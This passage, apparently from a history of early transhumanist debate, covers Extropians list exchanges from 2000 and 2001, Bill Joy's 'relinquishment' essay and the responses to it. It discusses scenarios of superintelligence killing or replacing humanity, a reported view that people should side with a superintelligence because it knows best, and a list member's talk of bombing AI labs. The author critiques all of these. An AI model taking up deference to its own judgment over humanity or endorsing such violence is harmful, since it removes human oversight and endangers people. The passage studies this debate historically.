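Den Otter had hinted at force. He wanted private groups to explain the danger to leading AI scientists and their funders. If that failed, he wrote, "one would have to resort to more, um, *coercive* means". Yudkowsky had told him in 1999 that one bullet would delay the AI by only a few years, and had compared using force to trying to steer a car by shooting out its tyres.

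Six months later, another member of the list, Eugene Leitl, was more explicit. Yudkowsky (2000), in a thread he titled *Eugene's nuclear threat*, quoted Leitl as saying that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat of the "Armageddon class". Leitl was making a statement about policy, not threatening the list or the institute, and he named no target. He added that he did not like where the logic was leading.

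Yudkowsky replied that one group would create one mind, and that at some point everyone else would have to trust the engineers. He was willing to trust the good intentions of any AI programmer who had not proved untrustworthy. Leitl said that if he was wrong, some researchers would be dead, but if the researchers were wrong, the dead would fill planets across millions of light years. Yudkowsky answered that Leitl's mistake would also be deliberate murder. He argued that, on the same principle, anyone who feared uploading could kill the people working on it, and Yudkowsky could kill Leitl for slowing down AI. Leitl did not claim to be exempt from that principle. He wanted to keep an open mind about solutions and to have people settle beyond the Earth, though he admitted that this would not protect them from a superintelligence.

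Finney pointed out that Leitl had to assume that somebody's method would produce an AI, and that the AI would keep improving itself, want to wipe out humanity, and succeed. These doubts are sensible, but they don't defeat Leitl's arithmetic. If a raid killed a hundred researchers to save six billion people, it would break even at a one in sixty million risk of extinction, and no list of uncertainties can justify confidence that the risk is that low. The arithmetic is flawed because it assumes the raid would prevent the catastrophe, when it might only hand the work to a more secretive team, and because it leaves out everyone else who would bomb a laboratory based on a similar calculation.

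Finney's fifth assumption was that the end of humanity would be bad, but he thought that replacing humanity with a far more conscious and intelligent form of life "may not be entirely evil", since people destroy less advanced creatures whenever they eat. He reached this view by stepping back from humanity and forgetting that "we ourselves might be targets", which the people being killed could hardly be expected to do.

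By the end, Leitl said the logic had driven him to a position he once would never have imagined holding. He did not plan to campaign for it, because he was more interested in nanotechnology. Yudkowsky asked whether Leitl hadn't just proposed bombing nanotechnology laboratories.

Two days later, Andrew Lias said that he did not mind if humanity turned into something more intelligent and capable, but he was afraid of an extinction without continuity, in which people simply ceased to exist. The approach of the Singularity "scares the hell out of me", he wrote, and he would probably lobby to prevent or safely delay it if he knew of any workable way. Since he knew of none, he planned, like den Otter but without the threats, to be an early adopter and hope that amplifying his own mind would not be like jumping off a cliff.

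Leitl replied that he would be surprised if the Singularity did not come before 2050, and that people could at best delay it. He expected to live about another sixty years anyway. If it went badly, he could "only die once", perhaps nastily but quickly, and if it went well, he might live forever. This is a reasonable way for one man to think about his own death, but it is much less reassuring about humanity, which had no sixty-year limit and whose extinction would also rule out everyone who might have lived afterwards.

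## Bill Joy's warning and the reaction outside the movement

Yudkowsky put his Sysop plan to den Otter on 12 March 2000. The next day the April issue of *Wired* went on sale, and a far larger public read that serious technologists expected machines to replace people. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote the cover story, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He was an unlikely person to raise the alarm because he had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded Sun in 1982 and become one of the best-known engineers in the computer industry. Markoff (2000) covered the essay the day the issue went on sale and described it as a break with the industry's usual self-congratulation.

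Joy shared many of the extropians' expectations. Unlike most extropians, he thought people should prevent what they expected by giving up some kinds of research altogether, which he called "relinquishment".

### What alarmed Joy

Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, traces Joy's alarm to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI entrepreneur. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that a personal computer would match the processing power of a human brain around 2020, and he looked forward to people merging with their machines. Joy, who knew enough about chips to judge the hardware forecast himself, broadly accepted it. He expected that by 2030 engineers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That would take about twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months, which was roughly the pace the industry had already kept up.

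Joy took from Moravec the forecast that robots would eventually succeed the human race. Neither forecaster seemed troubled. Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, quotes Moravec as saying that people would turn into robots and that this was "both inevitable and desirable". Joy complained of "fatalism" among scientists, who talked as though everything would happen anyway. "We don't have to make our moral choices subject to Darwinism," he said. He thought people still had a choice, and he didn't want the future Moravec wanted.

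Joy based his argument on a comparison of nuclear weapons with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large plants. Joy argued that the newer technologies would need neither, so knowledge alone would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. The products of these technologies could also copy themselves. A single microbe or tiny machine that doubled every hour would become nearly 17 million in a day. Joy feared that somebody would engineer a selective plague, or that replicating machines would escape and destroy the biosphere, an accident that nanotechnologists called "gray goo".

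Joy had another reason to worry about robots, which could do harm without anyone misusing them. He thought it was only a small step from one intelligent robot to a species of robots that made improved copies of themselves. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an eyewitness account of a debate he took part in, reports that the machines' "mindlessness" worried him most. They might process vast amounts of information without any values to guide them, and could push people aside without ill will. Joy also shocked readers by quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, on how people might become dependent on machines.

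To prevent an engineered plague, governments have to keep dangerous knowledge from a few murderous people, but to prevent a robot species, they have to stop respectable companies from selling something customers want. Joy prescribed relinquishment for both, and Dixon noticed that he offered few practical steps. Joy admired the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. He thought people would understand what to give up if they could agree, as a species, on what they wanted, and he expected an arms race if they couldn't.

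### An afternoon at Stanford

On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec together at Stanford University to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The webcast's description, in the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, presents the event as a response to the books that Kurzweil and Moravec published in 1999. The Integrity Papers put the crowd at 700 to 800. Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel by leaving out anyone who would spend the day denying that machines could have minds, because he wanted to discuss how people should deal with such machines. This left Joy to make most of the case against building machine minds.

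Moravec answered Joy directly. In organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a transcript of his talk, he attributes most of the apprehension to fear of change. He notes that the recipe for dynamite has long been in books and that anybody can make a fertiliser bomb, yet societies have found ways to contain such attacks, much as organisms evolved immune systems after pathogens appeared. He says an engineered disease might do "considerable damage", but the world would then mobilise a thousand times as many people against it as had created it.

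A thousandfold advantage is only about ten doublings, so a germ that doubled every hour would cancel it in ten hours if defenders had to destroy the copies one at a time. They would need a defence that also multiplied, as immune cells do. But immune systems evolved as countless organisms died for lack of one. A species can adapt this way only if each attack leaves survivors, and Joy was worried about attacks that might leave none.

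Moravec suggested another way to escape disease, which was to "become non-biological". This would do little to reassure anyone who feared losing humanity.

Moravec put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero", because people could develop them on a small scale without special materials, which was also why they alarmed Joy. He added that a company with a slightly better process grows at its rivals' expense, so the incentive to continue was tremendous. Joy and Moravec could both be right. If the technologies were too dangerous to build but also impossible to stop, Joy's forecast would be correct but his remedy wouldn't work.

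Ralph Merkle, whose forecast den Otter had disputed, spoke for nanotechnology. Like Vinge, he argued that holding back would only let somebody else develop the technology first. Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and the eyewitness thought Merkle dodged the question. Late in the afternoon Kurzweil got a laugh with a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software, but less than half an hour later Kurzweil conceded that unrestrained development of everything was probably naive.

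### Whether anyone could give up a technology

Kurzweil soon turned that concession into a policy. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post to the Extropians list, quotes a letter in which Kurzweil says he and Joy disagree only about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He argued that if governments banned a whole field, the work would go underground and terrorists would end up with all the expertise, while narrower limits would give people more time to develop defences. Vinge liked the idea of granularity but thought a ban was probably bad if its enforcers had to keep the forbidden technology.

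In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000), an engineer whose master's thesis was on self-testing and self-replicating machines, suggested keeping a replicator's instructions outside the replicator so that it could not keep copying itself unaided. He doubted that gray goo could start by accident anyway. Nobody had managed to build a self-replicating machine in the half century since John von Neumann worked out the logic of one, and Toth-Fejel thought a designer would have to make a runaway version on purpose. He did admit that engineered microbes were a real problem.

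Safeguards like these would work well against accidents, but Joy's malicious individual would leave them out. It is also hard to see an equivalent for a superintelligence. A nanotechnologist can remove the ability to replicate and still have a useful device, but the intelligence that makes a superintelligence dangerous is also what its builders want.

Toth-Fejel had been depressed for months after reading Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the book that popularised nanotechnology, and he wrote that its visions still haunted him. But he thought Joy had made a moral mistake by accepting Kaczynski's assumption that people without work would be useless. Toth-Fejel held that every human being is worth more than the physical universe, which would invalidate de Garis's calculations about artilects. His accusation against Joy seems unfair, because someone can predict that a ruling elite will treat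 the unemployed as a burden without agreeing that they are one.

Toth-Fejel also expected truly intelligent robots to work out the Ten Commandments for themselves, including the one about honouring their parents. He cited the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in whose computer tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma "nice" programs had done well. But Axelrod's programs met one another repeatedly and could retaliate. People could not retaliate against a superintelligence, so the tournaments give little reason to expect it to be nice to them.

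The Singularity Institute replied to Joy in June 2001. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, but objected to Joy's use of "we". If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily end world hunger. As a test case, he invited anyone who hoped to halt the growth of computing power to first persuade every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

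Yudkowsky distinguished AI from technologies such as cloning. Opponents of cloning may be satisfied if they can keep it rare, but a single superintelligence could transform the world. As computers improved, AI would come within reach of uncooperative countries, then smaller factions, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". He thought that better hardware would reduce the skill needed to build an AI without reducing the skill needed to make it Friendly. Delay would therefore give less capable people the chance to build an AI.

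This is a better argument for haste than his earlier one about nanotechnology, because it does not depend on predicting when other people will go to war. But it assumes that the theory of Friendliness would make little progress during the delay. If researchers used the time to solve the problem and publish the answer, later and less gifted builders could copy it.

Yudkowsky also thought that people who find every risk of extinction unacceptable tend to choose badly. They might prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk over a plan with a certain risk of 20%. The first plan carries a total risk of 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. More generally, let q be the chance that relinquishment works and r the risk of extinction if people try it and fail. Relinquishment is then the safer choice if

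(1 − q) · r < 0.2

If a failed attempt at relinquishment would raise the risk from 20% to 90%, relinquishment needs about a 78% chance of working to be worth trying. If failure would raise the risk only to 25%, any chance of success above 20% is enough. So the answer depends on how much harm a failed attempt would do. Yudkowsky expected it to do a great deal, because a ban would take AI projects out of public view and give the advantage to countries or groups that cared less about safety. That is plausible, but he had no way of measuring it. He preferred what he called selective support, which means speeding up the technology one favors and doesn't require everyone's consent.

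### Critics of the forecast and of the forecasters

Outsiders made three complaints that are easy to confuse. Some thought the forecast was false, some thought it might come true and wanted people to prevent it, and some objected to the forecasters' attitude whether or not the forecast was right. Joy found the forecast believable, wanted people to prevent it, and disliked the forecasters' attitude.

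John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid thought Joy was wrong. They compared his essay with predictions from the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. The failed prediction about home reactors is a good reason to be careful when extrapolating from a new invention. The apocalypse is a weaker example, because a danger that has not materialised may still have been serious. Davies, in *Letters to the Editor*, questioned Joy's date of 2030, writing that much of the best AI research did not even need the full power of existing computers and that the main obstacle was people's poor understanding of intelligence.

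Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who coined the term "virtual reality", developed this doubt at length in "One Half of a Manifesto" (2000). He also objected to the forecasters' attitude, and called their outlook "cybernetic totalism". Lanier argued that hardware was improving exponentially while software remained unwieldy and brittle, and that believers were counting on the missing software to turn up like a god at the end of a play. He complained that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier. Kurzweil answered him point by point in "One Half of an Argument" (2001).

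Kurzweil answered Lanier's claim that software was lagging badly by telling him to try doing some real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. In 1985, he wrote, a $5,000 speech recognition program knew 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program knew 100,000 words and needed five minutes. But he also estimated that software productivity doubled only every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. Over thirty years, those rates would make programmers 32 times as productive and improve the price-performance of processors about a billionfold. Kurzweil's own figures therefore support Lanier's claim.

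Kurzweil's main answer was that programmers could copy the brain's methods instead of inventing their own. He expected detailed models of all the brain's regions within thirty years. He calculated that the useful part of the human genome holds about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, and inferred that the brain's initial design could not be extremely complex. A short design can still be very hard to find. But Kurzweil also argued that programs could organise themselves by learning, so nobody would have to write out every rule. Later developments have supported this argument. Today's most capable AI systems learned most of what they can do from data, although their developers did not build them by copying the brain region by region.

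Lanier also objected to people who held that subjective experience doesn't exist or doesn't matter. Kurzweil agreed, writing that a world with no conscious being to experience it "may as well not exist", and that no conceivable device could detect consciousness without building in philosophical assumptions. These two statements are awkward for anyone who is calm about machines replacing humanity, because no measurement could settle beforehand whether the replacement would be a total loss.

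Stewart Brand, best known for the *Whole Earth Catalog*, took the forecast of a Singularity seriously and wanted people to avoid such an event. He was working with the computer designer Danny Hillis on a clock meant to run for ten thousand years, to encourage people to think further ahead. In January 2001 Damien Broderick posted Brand's comments from *The Clock of the Long Now* to the Extropians list. Brand called the Singularity "a frightening prospect for humanity". He feared that some people would race ahead with new technology while others fell behind and could no longer understand the world. He assumed that humanity would "somehow dodge it or finesse it", partly by issuing warnings early and building in correctives.

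Another list member, Anders Sandberg, had explained that the Singularity was the kind of planning horizon that Brand's group disapproved of. Somebody who believes that everything will change in 2030 has little reason to plan for 2040. Hillis described the millennium as such a horizon. When he was a child, he wrote, the future people thought about ended in 2000, and thirty years later it still did, as if it had been "shrinking one year, per year" for his whole life.

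Broderick thought Brand's complaint missed the point because, in his view, Brand had seen an enormous change coming and proposed to wait it out. He was right that disapproving of the Singularity does not make it go away. Brand's complaint about attitude is still a good one, because Singularitarians were uncertain about their dates. Yudkowsky expected the Singularity in 2008, and anyone who had stopped planning for later years on that basis would have been badly unprepared when it did not arrive.

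Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, cared less about whether the forecasters had their dates right. In *Enough* (2003), he argued that people should refuse to engineer their children's genes, and should limit robotics and nanotechnology too, because these technologies threatened what makes human lives meaningful. In his example, finishing a marathon means something to a runner because she might have failed, and it would mean much less if her parents had bought her the genes for it. McKibben therefore wanted these restrictions even if the technologies killed nobody, and he thought it was a mistake to want to go beyond human limits. His example works better for sport than for medicine, since few patients would value their recovery less because a cure had made it easy. But it explains why a promise of safe transformation would not have satisfied everyone who objected to Moravec.

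### What the public thought

Joy told Chaudhry in April 2000 that the industry had shown no broad concern, but that ordinary people seemed "more able to get the point". His warning had reached many of them. Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) describes reactions arriving by email, fax and phone within hours. *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy* lists seven broadcasters and programmes on which he appeared between 13 and 17 March, including CNN and *Good Morning America*.

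The July issue of *Wired* carried responses from 85 readers. The list member who reported this had expected them to criticise Joy as harshly as the extropians had, and was disappointed that most were favourable. Readers of Salon (2000) were less impressed. Dale Fitzgerald asked who would decide which people got which technologies, and another reader pointed out that nanotechnologists had been discussing most of Joy's worries for over a decade.

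Letters and press coverage show that Joy's essay interested journalists and moved some readers, but not how many people shared his fears. The letter writers chose to write, editors chose what to print, and *Wired* had every reason to show that its cover story mattered. Some of the praise also did not imply agreement. The novelist Bruce Sterling, for instance, mainly applauded Joy for having a moral crisis in public.

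On the day the magazine went on sale, M. E. Smith predicted on the Extropians list that an "overwhelming majority" of humanity would side with Joy once the issues became better known. Another member replied that extropians did not want gray goo or a plague any more than Joy did. They did accept that humanity might become entirely non-biological, which many people would consider no better than extinction. The same member noted that most people would not fight their own children for the Earth but would fight Moravec's mind children, and attributed this to "mindless genetic programming". But Moravec's comparison depends on parents' love for their children, which also comes from evolution. If that origin discredits the wish to resist the machines, it equally discredits the wish to make way for them as one would for a child.

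## The January 2001 exchange about accepting human extinction

Ten months after Joy's essay appeared, the extropians were still arguing about how outsiders saw them. Broderick's message about Stewart Brand had started a discussion of the Singularity that turned to optimism. On 15 January 2001 Charlie Stross, a British writer who later became known for science fiction about the Singularity, asked why people linked extropianism with "unmitigated optimism" and why some treated it as a joke. He thought that new technologies had side effects, sometimes disastrous ones, and that extropians would look like idiots if they insisted otherwise. Eugene Leitl, who three months earlier had talked about bombing dangerous laboratories, asked where this unbounded optimism was. Stross pointed to the Extropian Principles, the movement's statement of its values.

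More replied that an earlier version of the principles had called for "Boundless Expansion", but that no version had called for boundless optimism. He admitted that extropians had at first talked mostly about the good possibilities, partly because somebody had to. He said they now paid more attention to the dangers, and mentioned their responses to Joy. He thought they seemed absurdly hopeful to people because they wanted to defeat ageing and death, which most of humanity considers inevitable or even healthy, and he would not apologise for that. Yudkowsky wrote that he took pride in pointing out "an ominous cloud of doom" whenever he was the first to spot one. He asked whether people would condemn him just for thinking that humanity had a significant chance of surviving.

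Emlyn (2001), another member of the list, argued in *Optimism, was Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea* that optimism is useful only when nobody knows how things will turn out. The list had debated nanotechnology endlessly without deciding whether people should pursue it, so members had to fall back on their core values and go ahead out of faith in people. This is a reasonable way to make a choice when a mistake wouldn't ruin everything, but a poor way to decide whether to risk everybody's life, because a more pessimistic person has just as good a reason to refuse and will die too if the optimists are wrong.

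The next day, Stross told More that he had last read the principles about three years earlier and might be wrong about them. He mainly worried that intelligent, well-meaning people could reach radically different conclusions, and that what one group considered rational might look like lunacy to another. Fehlinger had already given the list an example of this.

### A dip in the growth curve

Fehlinger thought that outsiders had reason to fear more than the extropians' optimism. He wrote that some members could accept events that would horrify most people, and gave Yudkowsky as his example. Yudkowsky had said "on many occasions" that once humanity had lasted long enough to produce a superintelligence, its ultimate fate was "of no consequence". Fehlinger suspected that this attitude was part of what alarmed people like Joy.

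Fehlinger had heard Kurzweil speak at the PC Expo trade show the previous summer. Kurzweil showed a graph of economic growth and pointed out that the Great Depression was a visible dip, which later growth had more than made up for. Fehlinger thought that someone might one day draw a similar graph spanning the extermination of humanity, perhaps after a war like the one de Garis predicted. If the Singularitarians were right about how fast machine intelligence would grow, the loss of several billion human brains might be a "barely-visible glitch". To the minds looking back, the loss might matter no more than road deaths matter to a society that wants cars, or than a few dead cells matter to a person.

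Fehlinger gave no figures, but it is easy to supply some. In his FAQ about the meaning of life, Yudkowsky put the raw power of a human brain at about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Six billion people therefore have

6 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 6 × 10²⁶

operations per second between them. Suppose that machines throughout the solar system later reach 6 × 10³². Humanity's share of that total would be

(6 × 10²⁶) / (6 × 10³²) = 1/1,000,000

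About one American in 7,000 died on the roads in 2001. As a share of the whole, human extinction would therefore be a loss well over a hundred times smaller than a year of US road deaths.

A millionfold increase in computing power takes about twenty doublings, or about forty years at the two-year doubling time Yudkowsky gave in the FAQ. Fehlinger wrote of "a few years", so he was assuming that superintelligences would make computing power grow much faster. But even the initial drop in total computing power would be small. If people and machines had equal computing power when humanity died, the total would fall by half, and one doubling would restore it.

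The figure of a millionth depends on how much the machines grow afterwards, which makes no difference to the people who died. Ten more doublings would cut humanity's share to about a billionth, but six billion people would still be dead. The comparison with the Depression also fails, as Fehlinger may well have intended. Most people who lost their jobs in the 1930s lived to see the recovery, but an exterminated humanity would get none of the later growth.

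The total also doesn't show whether humanity ended by killing, replacement or transformation. If humanity had survived on Earth with its brains unchanged, the total would be 6.000006 × 10³², a difference too small to see on a graph. Someone who judged futures by this number alone would have to accept everybody's death in exchange for machines that ran 0.001% faster, and be indifferent to whether those machines felt anything.

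Nobody in the thread claimed that total computation was what mattered, though de Garis came closest when he calculated how many people one artilect was worth. Kurzweil thought that a world with no conscious beings might as well not exist. Fehlinger was concerned with how people experience the dips in such curves. He wrote that the Depression was a time of almost unimaginable suffering for those who lived through it, and that many would think anyone who could contemplate an extermination with detachment must be "a bit of a monster".

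### Replacement and the niche

Fehlinger had asked the list to think about killing. Most of the replies dealt with gentler ways for humanity to end.

Finney wrote about machines replacing humans, and thought it mattered little whether people's descendants were "meat or metal". He asked why anybody should be horrified that "we will die and our machines live on" when hardly anybody is horrified to die and leave children behind. He borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind children" and said that people who honour the children of their bodies but fear the children of their minds must love their bodies and hate their minds. He acknowledged that a baby looks cute and a robot looks soulless, but he blamed this on evolution and culture, and thought people could set the prejudice aside for a moment. He thought most of those who laughed at extropians had never heard the argument, and he expected more of them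 to be persuaded.

Finney's question depends on what he called the "conventional belief" that everyone will die. Most people accept this and take some comfort in their children, but extropians did not accept it. The day before, More had refused to apologise for opposing a culture that treats death as inevitable. If ordinary death is an outrage that technology should end, as most extropians thought, it is still an outrage when the survivors are machines. Finney could make this argument to people who accept death, but it was a strange one to make to extropians. It also gave no comfort about Fehlinger's war, in which people would die early and all at once.

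Stross doubted that replacement would happen. He argued that new technologies rarely destroy old ones and usually push them into a niche, which makes society more complex. Films made the theatre smaller without abolishing it, television did not eliminate films, and the internet had not eliminated television. He added that he would be "somewhat surprised and offended" if anyone began to argue for a Singularity that required the human species to get out of the way, but he had no objection to machines that politely offered to coexist.

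Theatres survived because people still wanted to go to them. Humanity could keep a similar niche only if the machines wanted it to or had no use for what was in the niche. Horses may be a closer comparison than theatres, since they are living things whose work was taken over by a machine. Cars did not wipe them out, but fifty years later America had far fewer horses, and their owners decided how many there would be. Stross's examples make total extinction look less likely without making the niche look very safe.

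Stross was also surprised by a view that others had already expressed. Moravec had advised people to bow out when they could no longer contribute, and de Garis had ranked human extinction as a smaller loss than never building artilects. Stross's objection is still important because it does not depend on his forecast. Even if the niche disappeared, he would think it wrong to demand that people make way for progress. Of all those who replied, he came closest to saying that the builders of a superintelligence owed something to the people already alive.

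### Human-ness and 150,000 deaths a day

Dale Johnstone asked Fehlinger to be more careful when quoting people, saying that Yudkowsky must have meant "human-ness" rather than living people. On that reading, Yudkowsky accepted only the transformation of humans. Yudkowsky thanked Johnstone, then listed what he had and had not changed his mind about.

He named three convictions that he said he had held since he first heard the word "Singularity". One of the main moral reasons for it was to stop the 150,000 deaths that occurred on Earth every day. There was no conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity. And if any parts of human-ness turned out to be a bad idea, people should "ditch them and be done with it". Other views had changed:

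| Question | Earlier view | View in January 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| What should people assume by default? | Objective morality | Friendly AI |
| Could individuals opt out of the Singularity? | No | Yes |
| Might it take extra effort to make a superintelligence friendly? | No | Yes |
| When would the Singularity happen? | 2025 | 2008 |

With the last two changes, Yudkowsky had come to believe that the work might be harder than he had thought and that he had seventeen fewer years to do it.

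The daily deaths are a serious answer to the charge of coldness, because they show that Yudkowsky was thinking about living people, but they are a less convincing reason to hurry. At 150,000 a day, about 55 million people die in a year. Suppose that a successful Singularity would end death and that a failed one would kill everybody. Waiting a year would then mean at most 55 million more deaths. But if the extra year's work cut the risk of failure by one percentage point, it would save an average of 60 million of the six billion people alive, not counting anyone who might be born later. Anyone who cites the daily deaths as a reason to hurry also has to count the deaths that hurrying could cause, and Yudkowsky had just conceded that friendliness might take extra work.

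His claim that there was no conflict of interest was less reassuring than it sounds. In his April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, three months after this exchange, he considered a future in which superintelligences break people up for atoms. As he had told den Otter, people enhanced enough to understand the issues might then agree and kill themselves. If a person's real interest is whatever she would want after such an enhancement, her interests can never conflict with those of a superintelligence that is right. But this holds even if she and everyone she knows end up dead. Few of the people Fehlinger had in mind would have taken "no conflict of interest" to include that outcome.

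The remark about ditching parts of human-ness matched his earlier writing. In 1998 Yudkowsky had made fun of people who expected to still enjoy chocolate as superintelligences, and had written that he would not hesitate to lose his own arbitrary goals. He also imagined a future, to which he gave a low probability, in which people grow until nothing of their old personalities remains, while copies of their earlier selves stay active as an archive. He thought this was probably the most enjoyable future from a human point of view. His inclusion of the archive suggests that he cared about people.

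Samantha Atkins also defended transformation. She did not see why anyone would call it cold-blooded to work towards "the metamorphosis of humanity into something that transcends humanity", especially if the people who stayed behind had room to do as they wished. She also doubted Fehlinger's account, drawn from Moravec's book, of predatory Exes. She wrote that space was vast and that its inhabitants would probably value extra hands, minds and viewpoints too much to waste energy "squabbling at the doorway".

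Atkins let the stay-at-homes do anything except stop people who saw things differently. This is fair if the change endangers only the people who choose it, as when a neighbour uploads himself and moves to Saturn. But if the change might also produce a mind that takes the Earth apart, the stay-at-homes need the right to stop it more than any other right.

The following year a member of the list suggested that people who disliked transhumanism could opt out, as the Pennsylvania Dutch do when they shun electricity and cars. In *Enemies, enemies all around*, Stross (2002) replied, "No they can't, and that's the problem," and began listing everyone likely to feel threatened. The Pennsylvania Dutch can do without cars because their neighbours' cars don't destroy their farms. Yudkowsky's change of mind about opting out was therefore welcome, but people could do so safely only if a superintelligence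 respected their choice. He could promise to try to build one that would, but not that they would be safe if he failed.

### Whether Fehlinger had been fair

Fehlinger apologised that evening for anything he had missed in Yudkowsky's recent work. He said he had been paraphrasing from memory, had certainly not meant that Yudkowsky was a monster, and had perhaps been misleading in mentioning him so close to de Garis and Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist with similar forebodings. He said he had picked on Yudkowsky only because his essays had such "verve and personality". But Fehlinger did not think he had been careless. He had read the essays with some attention since 1997, and he "could have sworn" they claimed that rational people should help to create a superintelligence, that the fate of humanity would then be largely up to the superintelligence, and that if humanity and the superintelligence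 seemed to conflict, rational people should side with the superintelligence because it would know best.

All three match the case Yudkowsky had made between 1996 and 1999. His remark to the list that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived is nearly the same as what Fehlinger reported.

"Of no consequence" was too strong, because Yudkowsky's indifference depended on human lives turning out to have no real value, and he hoped that they had some. In the September 1999 post where he hoped for endless growth for every human being, he also quoted a comic song he had written, in which nanotechnology gives people long life and a brewery, creates their paradise, and then turns it into goo. He did not say which of the two futures he preferred. That December, asked about the purpose of AI, he said that it would end human history "before it gets ugly". He said this because he was worried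 about a nanotechnological war, not because he welcomed extinction, and he thought that AI was probably better than "sticking with human minds until we manage to blow ourselves up".

Yudkowsky cared about humanity's fate but had persuaded himself that it should not affect his decision to build a superintelligence.

The paraphrase was also out of date. Yudkowsky's list of changes shows that by January 2001 he treated what happened to people as part of the engineering problem. Fehlinger wrote, accurately, that Yudkowsky "has said" these things, but a reader would naturally have assumed that he still believed them.

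Johnstone was right that Yudkowsky cared about living people, but his correction was less accurate than the statement it corrected. When Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that under certain conditions "we're dead", he meant literal death rather than the loss of human-ness, and the spare atoms he kept mentioning were the ones in people's bodies. He often joked about these possibilities. For example, he expected some readers to react to the scenario involving immortal souls the way Curly of the Three Stooges reacts when Moe pokes him in the eyes. The verve that Fehlinger admired made the essays readable, but it also made Yudkowsky sound calmer about mass death than he probably was.

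### "The Cassini Division" and the public's mistrust

Fehlinger had predicted that the mainstream would always mistrust enthusiastic Singularitarians, and that journalists and novelists would go on portraying them as the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod had in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. The novel's "Outwarders" are people who abandoned the rest of humanity to become something greater, and some of their descendants now live as vast, fast-thinking minds on Jupiter. The narrator belongs to a force that guards the human worlds against them. She regards them as machines without real feelings and wants to destroy them. Den Otter's plan to upload a small group and escape into space resembled the Outwarders' origin.

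Stross objected that MacLeod's view was not that simple. The novel was the third of four, after *The Star Fraction* and *The Stone Canal*, but the American publisher had released it first because it thought the politics of the earlier two would confuse American readers. Stross recommended reading them in order, since the last, *The Sky Road*, changes how the reader sees the previous three. Fehlinger admitted that he had read only the one book and was glad to hear that the series as a whole was subtler. Stross's explanation answers any complaint against MacLeod, but it is weaker evidence that Fehlinger was wrong about the public, because many American readers would have started with the same book and come away with the same impression.

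He did not expect better explanations to help. He thought that people "with more conventional horizons" saw anyone willing even to contemplate the end of humanity, whether by death or by metamorphosis, as cold-blooded. He had learned this at school in 1963 or 1964, when he brought up "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter in Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*. His teacher reacted with scorn, anger and, he thought, some fear, and told the rest of the class that cyborgs and personal immortality were nonsense. He now doubted that anybody could "candy-coat this stuff for the masses", or that they should.

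Fehlinger's teacher was reacting to immortality and cyborgs, neither of which kills anyone, so his story is about transformation rather than extinction. So is Stross's more hopeful account of public fear. Stross wrote that most people want security, and that change on this scale would disrupt their lives about as much as a major war. He thought it perfectly rational for someone who expects to live seventy-odd years, and needs twenty or thirty of them to raise children and pay for a house, to refuse to gamble on the unknown. But he expected the resistance to fade as people learned what the changes involved. They had once been silly about test-tube babies and had since calmed down, and he thought they would get over their fear of cloning when vets began to advertise identical twins of elderly pets.

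Companies have since sold cloned cats and dogs, but most people still firmly oppose cloning human beings. Test-tube babies are a better example, but they also show the limits of the argument. People stopped worrying because they could see thousands of healthy children. They might also learn to accept uploading by watching what happened to the first volunteers and talking to them afterwards. Nobody can be reassured this way about a superintelligence that may kill everyone, because the first failure would leave no one to learn from it.

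Extropians did face some mistrust. Two weeks before the exchange, members had been discussing a *Chicago Tribune* article that compared extropians to "religious mystics". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew the movement well, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that extropians wanted to get rid of governments, moral strictures "and eventually humanity itself". James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, complained that the list generally dismissed catastrophes as "easily remediable or acceptable risks", a charge that Yudkowsky disputed in January 2002. These three critics do not represent public opinion, and two of them were close to the movement, but all three had noticed something like the equanimity that Fehlinger described.

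Hughes's complaint only partly fits the January exchange. Nobody told Fehlinger that an extermination would be easy to put right, or that it was an acceptable loss. Finney changed the subject to descendants, Johnstone and Atkins to transformation, and Yudkowsky to the people who were already dying. Only Stross said plainly that he would object if humanity had to disappear.

Yudkowsky grew more worried about appearances. In December 2001 he told the list that some of its discussions were making him feel sick, and that outsiders held all transhumanists responsible for what members said in public. In *One humanity, all in the same boat*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that he was tired of hearing people call the Singularity a form of Social Darwinism in which the slow runners have to leave the race. At the start of the year he had blamed the movement's reputation on reporters who had "utterly failed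 to do their homework". That may have been true of the reporters, but it did not apply to Fehlinger, who had been reading his essays for about four years.

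## How Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to expect indifference by default

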